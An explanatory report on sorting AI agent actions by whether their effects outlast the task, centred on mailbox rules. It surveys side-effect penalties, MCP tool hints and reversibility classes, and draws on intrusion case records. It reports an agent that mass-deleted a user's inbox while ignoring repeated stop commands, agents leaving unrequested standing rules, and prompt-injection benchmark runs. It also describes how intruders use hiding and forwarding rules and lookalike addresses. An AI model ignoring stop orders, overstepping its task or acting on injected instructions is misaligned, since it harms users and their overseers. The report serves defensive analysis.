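# Classifying agent actions by whether their effects persist after the task ends

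## What it means for an effect to outlast the task

AI agents carry out tasks for people by operating other software, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a code repository. Some of the changes they make end with the task. Others last for weeks or years, and a few keep causing new effects during that time. Classifying an agent's actions by persistence means sorting them by what they leave behind and what it would take to end it. Investigators of email and cloud break-ins have faced the same problem for over a decade, and their published records supply much of the evidence.

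A user might ask an email assistant to "sort out this month's invoices." The assistant could create a folder, move the invoices into it and flag two of them with a payment reminder. It could write to a supplier whose invoice lacks a number. It could also set up a rule that files every future message with "Invoice" in the subject line, although the request was only about this month. If the invoices have to reach an accounting program, it might connect that program to the mailbox or give a bookkeeper access to the folder. Several of these actions are standard product features. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant can move, copy, delete and flag messages, create folders and manage inbox rules in Outlook on a typed request, and Microsoft's instructions for creating rules use filing "Invoice" mail as an example.

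A month after the task ends, the folder still exists but does nothing. The reminder has already gone off. The rule has filed every matching message since, and the accounting program can still read the mail.

### The basic terms

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides with some independence what to do, and acts to reach goals its user has set. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) counts the software around the language model and its permissions as part of the agent too, and points out that a weak model can hold broad credentials. The model's output changes the world through a tool call. The model names an operation and its details (move this message to that folder), the surrounding software passes the request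 to the mail service, and the mail service carries it out.

A task ends when the agent finishes its assignment or someone stops it, and its working session closes. Many agents then forget everything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes this as the usual design, in which an agent receives a task, acts and resets, and contrasts it with agents that carry memories, credentials and triggers from one task to the next. But resetting an agent doesn't undo the changes it made elsewhere. A mail rule that an assistant created in March still files mail in June, when the assistant may have no memory of creating it.

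A side effect is a change an action makes beyond the result the user asked for. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, a 2026 test of personal assistants, borrows the idea from earlier safety research, where it meant an agent disturbing parts of its surroundings not mentioned in the task. The test therefore grades the final state of every simulated mailbox as well as what the agent reported.

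A persistent effect is a difference the action made that still exists after the task ends, whether or not anyone asked for it. The folder of invoices is a persistent effect but not a side effect, because the user wanted it. A stray calendar entry that the agent made and deleted before finishing was a side effect, but it did not persist.

### Persistence as a comparison

An action has a persistent effect at time t after the task ends if W(t), the state of the relevant accounts at that time, differs from W₀(t), the state they would have been in if the agent had not taken the action.

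The comparison could instead use the state before the task, which is known. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on limiting what AI systems disturb, treats this "initial state baseline" as one of several options. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a simulated environment for measuring side effects, points out that this baseline attributes to the agent everything that would have changed anyway. If forty messages arrive while the assistant sorts invoices, all forty count as the assistant's effects.

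Comparing the state after an action with the state before it can also miss a real effect. In January 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion at several energy companies in which the attacker created a rule that deleted all incoming mail. The victim's list of messages may look the same as it did an hour earlier, even though every new message that would have been there without the rule is missing.

The right comparison is also hard to make, partly because nobody can observe W₀. In a simulation, researchers can rerun the world without the agent. *SafeLife* does this many times because its world is so chaotic that even two runs without the agent differ. The owner of a live mailbox can't rerun it and has to infer W₀ from a record of what the agent changed. That is easy for a mailbox rule but close to guesswork for a sent message, because it depends on what the recipient would have done otherwise.

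Comparing an agent's action with doing nothing can also miss harms that would have happened anyway. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would mean a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In the milder mailbox case, if a colleague would have set up the same rule the next day, the assistant's rule makes no difference from then on. The owner would still want to know where the rule came from, so the comparison needs a log of changes alongside it.

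Taken literally, the definition is also too broad, since nearly every action leaves some trace, if only a line in a log. It therefore seems to need a list, made in advance, of which parts of the world count. Chen (2026) gives such a list in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper on insuring agents action by action. The list includes ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions.

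Much of the older research used a baseline to penalise agents for departing from it, which distorted their incentives. *Low impact agency* points out that an agent held to the world in which it never acted has a reason to reverse what it has already done, even where the reversal causes harm. Using the baseline only to describe effects creates no such incentive. If a user asks an agent to file invoices, the comparison shows that they are now in a folder and would otherwise be scattered through the inbox, which is the change the user wanted.

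### Undoing, acting and harming

It is easy to confuse three questions about a persistent effect: whether someone can restore the earlier state, whether the effect is still acting, and how much harm it does.

Chen's definition makes persistence depend on reversibility. A change counts only if the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse it, within time and cost limits fixed by contract. An insurer may have good reason to define it this way, but under generous limits the definition might exclude a mailbox rule, which takes seconds to delete (Copilot removes one on request, after asking for confirmation). The rule still acts on every new message until someone deletes it, and people don't delete rules they have forgotten or never knew about.

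Conversely, an effect can be permanent even when nothing is left running. Wang and colleagues include the case of an agent, built on the OpenClaw software, that began mass-deleting a user's Gmail inbox and ignored repeated commands to stop. By the time the user reached a computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

A rule also complicates undoing. The owner can remove the rule at any time, but that doesn't undo what it has already done. Deleting a filing rule doesn't put the filed messages back, though the owner can move them by hand. If the rule forwarded mail to an outside address, the owner can't retrieve the copies, and more accumulate each day the rule runs. Ding and colleagues observe that effects in the outside world often have no literal undo because the agent doesn't own what it changed. A firm can refund a payment or apologise for a message,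 but these are new actions that don't reverse the original one.

Whether an effect persists is also separate from whether it causes harm. A rule that files newsletters can run for ten years without hurting anyone, while a rule of the same form that files a supplier's payment reminders out of sight may lead to a late fee within the month. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might become catastrophic, makes the same point on a larger scale: a long-running process may stay tightly constrained, and one brief action could have lasting consequences. Persistence is therefore not a measure of danger, but it shows when oversight can still help. Permanently deleted mail had to be caught before the deletion, while checking a live rule next week still does some good if somebody knows to look.

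### Four kinds of persistent effect

Residue is a persistent effect that does nothing further by itself, such as a saved file or a sent message. A standing instruction, such as a mailbox rule or a scheduled job, keeps acting on new events. Standing access, such as the accounting program's permission to read the mailbox or the bookkeeper's access to the folder, lets a program or person act later. A self-propagating effect produces more effects of its own kind in other accounts or systems.

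The energy-sector intrusion was a clear example of the last. The attacker sent more than 600 phishing emails from a victim's account, and colleagues who clicked the link faced the same kind of attack themselves.

Standing access deserves its own category because its effects are still undecided when the task ends. A rule will do what its text specifies, but a program with permission to read a mailbox may do nothing for a year and then copy everything. Zhu and Cai similarly separate lasting authority from lasting memory and argue that durable permissions create a qualitatively different risk.

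### What break-ins can teach about agents

An account is the record an online service uses to identify a person or program, along with the associated data and settings. At sign-in, the service checks the password once and opens a session by giving the browser or app a temporary pass, often a small piece of data called a session cookie, so the password isn't needed again at every click. A password reset changes the password for future sign-ins, but it does not necessarily cancel passes already issued, and it leaves settings such as mailbox rules unchanged. An audit log is the service's dated record of who did what.

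Changing a stolen password may not end sessions that are already open, so the Finnish national cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, advises people who typed their password into a phishing page to change it immediately and then sign out of all sessions on all devices. In Microsoft's longer procedure for a compromised mailbox, the administrator disables the account or resets its password, cancels active sessions, and then checks the devices registered for the second sign-in step, the apps the user has consented to, the account's administrative roles and any mail forwarding. App passwords, which are for individual programs, still work after the main password is reset, so the user has to delete them too. Meanwhile, investigators review the audit logs from the first suspicious activity until the clean-up is complete.

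Each step in a clean-up guide is there because the other steps can leave something behind, so the guide is also a list of persistent effects, sorted by what ends them. We can check this against reports of actual cases. In the energy-sector intrusion, Microsoft concluded that "password resets alone are insufficient." The companies also had to cancel session cookies and delete the attacker's rules, and Microsoft's responders recommended reversing changes to the second sign-in step.

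Records of agent failures offer little of this kind. Wang and colleagues chose not to code their incidents for persistence because incident reports rarely document it consistently enough. However, they report 44 incidents in which permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose came to cover wider activities, which at least suggests that the problem is real for agents.

The best argument for borrowing from intrusion records is that agents and intruders often leave behind the same kinds of objects. Microsoft says the rules Copilot creates are standard inbox rules, so evidence about whether a rule survives a password reset should apply whether an assistant or an intruder made it.

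Evidence about how often intruders create such rules, or how well they hide them, may not apply to agents. MITRE's *Persistence* entry, from the American non-profit's public reference on cyber defence, describes an adversary trying to keep access even if the machine restarts or someone changes the password. An agent may leave a rule because the user asked for one, or because nobody designed a cleanup step. Copilot shows a summary of a new rule and waits for confirmation, and it lists existing rules on request, whereas an intruder would generally want to keep them hidden.

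Intruders also adapt to the clean-up. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko et al., 2014) studied Google accounts that people had hijacked by hand. Among victims whose password the hijacker had changed, 46% also had their email mass-deleted in October 2011, but only 1.6% did in November 2012. Google had begun offering to restore deleted content in the meantime, and the researchers believe hijackers gave up the tactic because it no longer worked. These figures depend on how attackers responded to one company's defences at the time, so they can't be used to predict what an assistant leaves behind after a task like sorting invoices.

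Intrusion reports probably undercount residue as well, since someone hunting an attacker has little interest in stray folders and half-written drafts. The two clean-ups also have different aims. The owner of a hijacked account wants everything the intruder made removed, while the user with the invoices wants to keep the folder, may or may not want the rule, and would probably be surprised to find the accounting program still connected a year later. Sorting those effects out requires a record of what the user asked for, which doesn't exist for a break-in.

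## Existing ways to classify agent actions

Most existing schemes classify agent actions by how much disruption they cause or whether someone can undo them. A new mailbox rule is a good test case for these schemes because it is easy to delete but keeps running until someone deletes it.

### Penalties for side effects

Much of the early work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. To discourage side effects, researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the agent disturbed its surroundings. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It measures how far an action puts other situations out of the agent's reach:

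d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0), summed over every state z in S

Here s is the state after the action and s′ is the baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is their number. R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. If the agent's best route from x to y takes N steps, R is γ^N, where γ is 1 or slightly less. R is 1 for the state the agent is in and 0 for a state it can never reach. The "max" counts only losses, so new possibilities don't cancel lost ones. The agent receives the task's reward minus β times d, where β sets how much side effects matter.

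Suppose an agent permanently deletes the only copy of an email. The agent can no longer reach any state that contains the email. If those states make up half of all states, and the agent could reach them before the deletion, the penalty with γ = 1 is 0.5.

A new mailbox rule scores very differently if the agent can delete it in one step. Any state the agent could have reached in n steps without the rule is now at most n + 1 steps away, because the agent can delete the rule and then take the same route. With γ = 0.99, a value the DeepMind researchers used in their experiments, each term in the sum is at most 0.99ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, which is never more than 0.01. The penalty is an average of these terms, so it can't exceed 0.01. With γ = 1, the penalty is zero.

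This calculation assumes that no mail arrives before the deletion, but a rule matters because of what it does when mail arrives. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Two steps later, the vase falls off and breaks. If the baseline leaves out only the agent's latest action, it already includes the broken vase by then, so the agent is never penalized for it. They solve this by simulating both the actual state and the baseline state forward with the agent doing nothing, then comparing the two futures at every later step, with less weight on distant steps. In their model, doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off, so these simulations are fairly close to what happens after a task ends.

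With that addition, the penalty would apply to a rule that forwards mail to an outside address, because copies leave in one simulated future but not in the other, and the agent can't recall them. A rule that files mail in a folder would still score zero with γ = 1, since the agent could always move the messages back. But R measures what the agent could do if it kept working, and the agent usually stops working when the task ends.

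The experiments used small grid worlds, where the researchers could compute reachability between all pairs of states and had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. An equivalent model for a mailbox would have to predict next month's mail.

### Labels on tools

Today's agents mostly rely on much simpler labels. Many of them call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface in which a server offers tools and a client, the software around the model, decides whether to ask the user before calling one. The project behind the Model Context Protocol (2026) described its labels in a March post. Each tool can carry four yes-or-no hints:

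- whether it only reads (assumed no)
- whether its changes can be destructive (assumed yes)
- whether a repeat of the same call is safe (assumed no)
- whether it deals with an open world of outside parties (assumed yes)

The assumed values apply when a developer leaves a hint out, so a tool without labels counts as risky on all four.

A tool that creates mailbox rules is clearly not read-only, but it is less clear whether it is destructive. The C# reference for the Model Context Protocol contrasts destructive updates with "only additive updates," and a new rule adds an object to the mailbox without removing anything. On a literal reading, the tool is additive, even if the rule later deletes every message it matches. The hints also describe the tool as a whole, so they can't distinguish a call that creates a filing rule from one that creates a deleting rule.

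Google's *MCP Tools Reference* marks the tool that creates Gmail labels as neither read-only nor destructive. A developer who applied the same logic to a tool that creates filters (Gmail's name for mailbox rules) would mark it the same way, although a label is residue that does nothing by itself and a filter is a standing instruction that acts on later mail.

Some developers don't fill in the hints. For example, the source code on the *create filter* page in Glama's directory of MCP tools registers a Gmail filter tool without any hints, though the tool can forward messages to another address. A strict client would treat the tool as destructive and open to the outside world, which is about right for a forwarding filter. But it would treat an unlabelled tool for reading the calendar the same way, because it makes the same assumptions about any tool without hints.

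PolicyLayer, a vendor whose site rates agent tools by risk, rates another Gmail filter tool as medium risk because people can edit or delete filters without irreversible data loss. However, deleting a filter does not recall messages it has already forwarded.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to distrust hints from servers they have no reason to trust, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The project also says that a guarantee needs an enforced control, such as a sandbox, rather than a hint. In March 2026, its maintainers were considering five proposals for new or related hints, on topics such as trust, sensitivity and secrets. They suggested asking what a client would do differently because of each one. A hint that a tool "keeps acting after this call" would seem to pass that test, since a client could list any continuing effects for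 the user when the task ends. Developers could try this hint without changing the standard, because tools already have a free-form field for extra information.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped the built-in session and made each request independent, so the protocol now gives less indication of where a task begins and ends. A server can't use the end of a protocol session as the cue to remove a task's temporary rules.

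### Taxonomies that include duration

Two broader efforts touch on how long effects last. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop et al., 2024) classifies what happens when an agent taps buttons and changes settings in phone apps. The researchers drafted a taxonomy and revised it in four workshops with 12 experts in language models, AI safety and interface understanding. The final version has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones.

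A new mailbox rule fits several of these categories. The user's intent is "configuration." The user can undo the rule in one step or a few, and a separate category covers what remains afterwards, such as an editing history or a confirmation email. The category for scope of impact distinguishes immediate effects from "enduring or subtle" ones and from effects that appear only in the future. One workshop participant had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and didn't notice at first, but the change affected her learning for a long time. A forgotten mailbox rule can similarly keep affecting a user's email unnoticed.

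The "enduring or subtle" category combines two different properties, lasting a long time and being hard to detect. A shared folder that everyone in the office uses may last for years, while a rule that deletes one message and is removed within an hour may go unnoticed. Someone reviewing an agent's work would need to know which property an effect has.

The study also gives no evidence on whether language models can recognise enduring effects. Zhang and colleagues had people record 250 sequences of app actions that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent, added samples from two existing datasets, and asked five models to classify them. They left the scope category out of this part of the evaluation because nearly all the recorded actions had mostly immediate effects. Annotators rated the impact as at least moderate for 73.2% of the new recordings, but for only 7.8% of the usable samples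 from one existing dataset and 1.9% from the other. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores on the remaining categories are weak evidence about current agents, but the shortage of enduring effects in the data would affect a test of any model.

The US standards agency NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) address persistence most directly. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, describes seven ways to classify the tools that agents use, which about 140 experts came up with at a workshop. The risk-based approach separates whether actions are stateful, with "compounding, lingering effects," from whether they are reversible. This distinction is right for a mailbox rule, which persists after the task ends but can be reversed.

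However, neither of the two classifications NIST then presents uses it. One sorts tools by function, such as perceiving, reasoning or acting. The other sorts them by whether they can read or write, and whether they work in a trusted environment. The second puts a tool that makes rules in the same column as one that saves a draft, because both write. NIST invites others to add finer levels of write access.

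### Sorting by reversibility

Two papers from 2026 classify actions mainly by whether they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes so that users can change their instructions while an agent is working. It uses "idempotent" for actions that don't change the outside world, such as reading a file. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further step, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can lead to an acceptable result. For irreversible actions, no such step exists or its cost is prohibitive.

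An action a is reversible if some action a⁻¹ exists such that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Setting a flag, for example, is reversible because the flag can be unset. Creating a mailbox rule is reversible only until the first matching message arrives. It may then become compensable or irreversible without any further action by the agent.

When new instructions arrive, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them and rolls back from there. It doesn't check reversible actions, because they assume these never cause conflicts. If the user says halfway through "only this month's invoices, please," the search skips the rule, which stays in place unless the agent's new plan removes it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the method matched the quality of restarting from scratch while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. These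 runs tested how well agents adapt during a task, so they aren't evidence about what remains afterwards.

Chen's insurance scheme compares each action with a "safe default," a less committing action that serves the same intent. Examples include saving a draft instead of sending an email, and logging a proposed database change instead of making it. The safe default for creating a permanent rule for filing messages could similarly be to file this month's messages once, but none of Chen's examples replaces a lasting change with a temporary one.

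*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most detailed classification so far. It proposes five reversibility classes and applies them to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as no outside state changes | 333 |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider having seen the change | 31 |
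| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers access, credentials, availability and physical changes | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | 115 |

A call's most serious effect determines its class, and unknown tools count as R4. The class can also depend on the call's details, which improves on the MCP hints.

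The paper publishes no ratings for tools that create filters, shares or grants, but its definitions suggest some. A rule that files mail privately would be R1. A rule that forwards mail to outsiders should be R4, because the classes take consequences into account and disclosure can't be undone. Sharing a folder or granting an app access would be at least R3, since that class includes all changes to access and credentials.

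That last rating is odd for a scale of reversibility, because an owner can often revoke a share in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi list as a limitation that R3 combines actions that need a human to recover with access changes assigned to it by category. Putting access changes in R3 is probably sensible, since someone with access can do a lot of damage before it is revoked, but that reason has little to do with how hard the change is to undo.

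To compare their labels with the MCP hints, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Among the rest, tools that reach the outside world became R4, and the others became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 363 received the same class either way, while the hints gave 85 a higher class and 33 a lower one. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval. Under this translation, a filter tool without hints is R4. If its developer marks it as additive and confined to the mailbox, it becomes R1, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

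Neither set of labels is a reliable standard for judging the other. The registry is a draft made with AI assistance, and its only reviewer was Sufi, one of the two authors, who mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the registry, with 67 higher and 6 lower. Disagreement was greatest at R1, the class where a private mailbox rule would fall. The review kept only one of the registry's 31 R1 tools in that class and raised the other 30, whereas it kept 28 of 34 tools at R0 and 30 of 34 at R4. It may be much easier to agree that reading is harmless and disclosure is final than to agree on what counts as fully restorable, but a single AI-assisted review can't establish that.

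The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when different policies would have paused the agent for approval. In some runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link that to a particular action in 29 of them. Their policy, which puts tighter limits on sending data out once the agent has read some, would have paused the agent before all 29 actions. Requiring approval before every write would have caught 18.

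All 11 extra cases come from treating a web visit as a way for data to leak. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, their policy caught 18 cases, the same as the simple rule. The finer classes also failed to produce the drop in interruptions that the researchers had hoped for. In 1,209 harmless runs, their policy would have caused 1,904 interruptions and the simple rule 1,895. No agent was stopped during these runs, and each recording ends with its run, so the recordings would not show the later effects of a rule the agent left behind.

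Their experiments on recovery are more informative about lasting effects. In one, an agent created a database table and someone else later added a row to it. Dropping the table to undo the agent's change returned the database to its original state, but also deleted the other person's row. Similarly, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when the edits were on the same line.

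The longer an effect lasts, the more later work can build on it. Six months after an agent creates a rule for filing invoices, the user may have added conditions to it, or a colleague may be checking the folder where it puts them every Friday. Deleting the rule would still take one step, but it would no longer restore the way people worked before.

### Sorting by an intruder's purpose

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intrusion methods, groups techniques by what the intruder is trying to achieve. One of these goals is persistence, which ATT&CK defines as keeping access despite interruptions. This definition is narrower than the one in this report, which covers any effect that lasts after the task ends.

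ATT&CK lists mailbox rules in several categories. Rules that forward mail to an intruder are under collection, because their purpose is to gather information. Rules that hide warning messages are with the techniques for avoiding detection. Outlook rules that start malicious code when a certain message arrives are under persistence, as is adding permissions to a mailbox. All of these changes can outlast the intruder's session, but ATT&CK counts only some of them as persistence.

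Sorting by purpose makes sense for defenders, since knowing the purpose of one step helps them guess the next. It works less well for an assistant that creates a rule because a user asked for tidy invoices. The assistant has no hostile purpose to sort by, and an unwanted rule left by accident would have no place in the catalogue. Unlike the agent schemes, though, ATT&CK's definition covers which interruptions the effect would survive.

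### What the schemes leave unasked

The MCP hints and both reversibility schemes don't cover whether an effect ends by itself. A rule that files invoices until the end of the month therefore gets the same hints and classes as one with no end date. For a user who only wanted this month's invoices sorted, the end date is the main difference between the two rules.

Existing classifications also pay little attention to who will be around to undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi consider whether the party responsible for an action has the authority to reverse it, but only at the time of the call. If the action creates a mailbox rule, that party may well be the agent during the task. A month later, it is the mailbox's owner, who has the authority to remove the rule but may not know it exists.

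It also matters what would end standing access. A folder share, an app's permission to read mail and a device registered for sign-in would probably all be R3, although the owner has to remove each one separately.

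## Mailbox rules that keep running

Intruders have left mailbox rules behind in hijacked accounts for many years, and several companies have published figures and case histories.

### How a rule works

A mailbox rule performs an action on messages that meet a condition, such as coming from a certain sender or having a certain word in the subject line. The action might move the messages to a folder, delete them, mark them as read or forward them to another address. A rule without a condition applies to every message.

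According to Microsoft's *Edit or fix a broken rule in Outlook*, the conditions and actions in an Outlook rule determine where it runs. The mail server applies a server-side rule before the message reaches any of the user's devices, whether or not the user has signed in to Outlook. A client-side rule includes something that only the program on the user's computer can do, such as playing a sound, so it doesn't run until the user signs in there. Only classic Outlook, the older desktop program, has client-side rules, so every working rule in the newer version and on the web is server-side.

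A server-side mailbox rule that moves invoices would keep moving them even if the user switched off every device for two weeks.

Outlook rules can filter messages by the date they arrived. If the user wanted only this month's invoices, the assistant could limit the rule to messages received before the first of next month. After that date, the rule would stay in the list but no longer match new mail, so it would in effect change from a standing instruction to residue.

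Another option stops the server from applying later rules to any message that this rule matches. Suppose the user has a rule that copies invoices to a folder for the tax return, and the assistant adds its own invoice rule above it with this option on. The older rule stops working for invoices that the new rule matches, although it is unchanged and still appears in the list. A log of changes would record only the new rule.

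### Why a password reset leaves the rule in place

Changing a mailbox's password doesn't stop its rules, because the server applies them without anyone signing in. Shane Barney, chief information security officer at Keeper Security, explains in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 mailbox rules abused for exfiltration, persistence* that the service stores rules with the mailbox rather than with the credential, so replacing the credential doesn't affect them.

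This is why Microsoft's account recovery guide has separate steps for the password, forwarding addresses and suspicious rules. Forwarding needs its own step because there are two places to set it up. An administrator can see a forwarding address for the whole mailbox in the admin centre, while a rule that forwards selected messages is in the mailbox's list of rules. Someone who checks only one place can miss forwarding set up in the other.

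Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media about incidents in which mail was still going to an outside address months after the intruder lost access, because nobody had checked the rules. This is one responder's recollection, and none of the larger studies of hijacked accounts discussed below measured how long rules stayed in place, so the claim that rules last a long time rests mostly on how they work. That seems enough to show that a rule can survive a reset, but it doesn't show how often one lasts for a week or a year.

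### Forwarding mail and hiding it

Rules that forward mail out of the mailbox cause a different problem from rules that hide mail from its owner.

A forwarding rule leaks information. Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox forwarding rules* gives the example of an attacker who forwards every message containing words such as "finance" or "invoice." The owner still receives the originals, so the inbox can look normal. Microsoft warns that these rules are hard to spot because people create and edit rules all the time. Its investigators have to rule out harmless cases, such as someone forwarding mail between two of their own mailboxes.

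A hiding rule can keep the owner from noticing messages by deleting them, marking them as read or moving them to a folder the owner rarely opens. This can do damage even if no information leaves the mailbox.

TrendAI's *How AiTM Phishing Bypassed MFA to Hijack a Microsoft 365 Mailbox* describes an intruder who took over a finance employee's session and, over about three weeks, posed as a supplier to get the employee's company to send the supplier's payments to a different bank account. Because the real supplier would eventually complain about not being paid, the intruder created a rule in the shared accounts-payable mailbox that archived collection notices and marked them as read. A second rule hid the correspondence with the fake supplier.

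The third rule appeared on about day 29, several days after the last fraudulent email. It archived messages from finance colleagues that mentioned the change of bank details. The intruder's last recorded access was on day 30, so the rule could have archived most of these messages after the intruder had gone. The mail system had delivered the suppliers' and colleagues' messages, so the senders had no way to know that the employee would never see them.

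Some of what an intruder does to keep an owner from noticing stops when the intruder loses access. In the energy-sector intrusion, Microsoft found that the attacker read messages from people who doubted a phishing email, replied to them, and deleted both sides of the exchange. The replies would have stopped once the attacker could no longer sign in, but the rule that deleted incoming mail would have kept running.

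A forwarding rule is just as useful to an intruder who has lost access to the mailbox, since copies still arrive at the outside address. Proofpoint's *Mailbox rules in O365*, an April 2026 report by an email security company, describes intruders who instead use a rule to move interesting messages to an obscure folder and come back to read them. If they lose access, the intruders can no longer read the messages, but the owner still doesn't see them.

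Moving hidden messages back to the inbox doesn't undo the delay. If a rule hid a colleague's question until after a payment went out, the owner can no longer answer it in time.

Users also ask for rules that hide mail, as in "Keep newsletters out of my inbox." Such a rule is fine as long as the user knows what it catches, but the assistant may choose a condition that is slightly too broad. For example, a rule that archives every message containing "unsubscribe" might also catch a notice from the user's bank.

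### Hijacked Google accounts in 2012

A 2014 study by Bursztein and colleagues at Google and the University of California, San Diego, found that manual account hijacking was rare, at about nine cases per million active Google users per day in 2012 and 2013, but could be very harmful to the victims.

The researchers examined 575 accounts from November 2012 to find out how hijackers kept their scams going. They chose accounts whose owners' recovery claims clearly pointed to manual hijacking. Hijackers had set up forwarding rules in 15% of the accounts and changed the Reply-To address in 26%.

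The Reply-To address is where a mail program sends an answer. If a hijacker changes it in the account's settings, a friend who replies to a message from the victim's real address can write to the hijacker without noticing. Like a mailbox rule, this setting is a standing instruction, but it acts on outgoing mail. An assistant that changed the reply address for one mailing and didn't change it back would also redirect replies to later messages.

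Hijackers needed the replies because their scams took time. In a typical scam, the hijacker emailed the victim's contacts to say that the victim had been mugged abroad and urgently needed a loan. This took at least two rounds of email, one for the plea and one for the payment details, so even a quick scam might last a day or two. But in a separate sample of 5,000 recovered accounts, half the owners had their accounts back in less than 13 hours.

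Hijackers moved the conversation to a "doppelganger," an account of their own with an address that looked like the victim's. They used forwarding rules and the Reply-To setting to send mail there. Once a friend had started writing to the doppelganger, correcting the victim's settings wouldn't end the exchange. The researchers recommended that account recovery either clear these settings automatically or have the owner review them.

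The two percentages may overlap, so the share of accounts with at least one of the changes may be below 41%. The sample is drawn from recovery claims, so it also leaves out victims who never noticed anything. Some hijackers tried to stay hidden while the owner kept using the account, and set up filters that sent the hijacker's correspondence to the trash or spam folder. The sample is most likely to miss these cases, and the study gives no separate figure for hiding filters. The study covers one provider 14 years ago, so it is better evidence of what hijackers found useful than of how common these settings are now.

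### Microsoft accounts in 2025 and 2026

According to more recent figures on Proofpoint's own page, about 10% of compromised accounts in the fourth quarter of 2025 had at least one malicious mailbox rule that the intruder created shortly after getting in. The fastest appeared about five seconds after the takeover. VPN Central's *Microsoft 365 mailbox rules let hackers quietly intercept sensitive business emails* gives 40% and eight seconds, but SC Media reports 10%, as Proofpoint does.

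Five seconds is too fast for someone clicking through a settings menu, and Proofpoint notes that attackers can now create rules on many accounts automatically. People who hijacked Google accounts in 2012 spent an average of three minutes just deciding whether an account was worth exploiting by looking through it.

Intruders also seem to put little effort into naming their rules. The most common name was a single full stop, at 16%. The top five were all short strings of full stops or semicolons and made up about 43%. Proofpoint thinks that intruders are confident nobody will look, and that many may be using the same tools or copied code. An assistant would more likely call its rule "Invoices," which is more helpful to the owner but also makes the rule easy to mistake for one the owner created.

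The most common actions all hide mail, either by deleting messages from certain senders or with certain words, or by moving messages to the Conversation History or Archive folder. The figures don't show whether intruders have switched from forwarding mail to hiding it since 2012, because Proofpoint doesn't publish the share of rules that forward mail and Google's researchers didn't publish the share that hid it. The two samples also come from different mail services and different kinds of intrusion.

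Proofpoint doesn't give the number of accounts behind its 10% either, so we can't tell how precise the figure is. It also covers only rules created soon after the takeover, so it might exclude an intruder who waited three weeks before creating a first rule.

How often intruders create hiding rules depends on what they are trying to do. Arctic Wolf's *Payroll Pirates* describes a phishing campaign that targeted hundreds of organisations in July 2026. The intruders mostly kept their stolen sessions alive and read mail about payroll and payments. Arctic Wolf found hiding rules in only a small subset of the affected accounts, where a person seems to have taken over from the automated system. An overall figure such as 10% could combine campaigns like this one with others in which almost every account gets a rule. An account with no suspicious rules may still have an intruder reading its mail.

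### An address that outlived the break-in

One of Proofpoint's cases involved an effect outside the mailbox. An intruder took over an employee's account and created a rule that moved all mail from an outside email provider to the RSS Subscriptions folder, which few people open. The intruder then used the employee's address to sign up with that provider, and the rule hid the confirmation messages. This gave the intruder an outside address almost identical to the employee's real one.

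Next, the intruder found an email thread with a supplier about a payment, copied in the lookalike address, and asked about the status of the transaction. The supplier replied that it had gone through about a week earlier. A few days later, an alert from Proofpoint led to the account being suspended and its password changed.

Proofpoint's best guess is that the intruder planned to say the money had never arrived and ask for a second payment. It doesn't report that anyone actually asked for one. It also infers that the lookalike address "likely remains active." The address could survive because it belonged to an account with another company and didn't depend on the employee's password.

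The effects left behind in this case end in different ways. The employee or an administrator could delete the rule. Neither could delete the lookalike address, which is a form of standing access because it lets the intruder rejoin the conversation later. They could only ask the email provider to close it. The supplier also had a copy of the thread with the false address in it, so a reply to everyone could reach the intruder again. The most the employee's company could do was warn the supplier.

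The rule was in some ways the least important of these, because it had served its main purpose once the intruder had the new address. Deleting it afterwards wouldn't have undone much. Someone who checked only for effects still running in the mailbox would have found the rule but wouldn't have learned that the intruder had the address.

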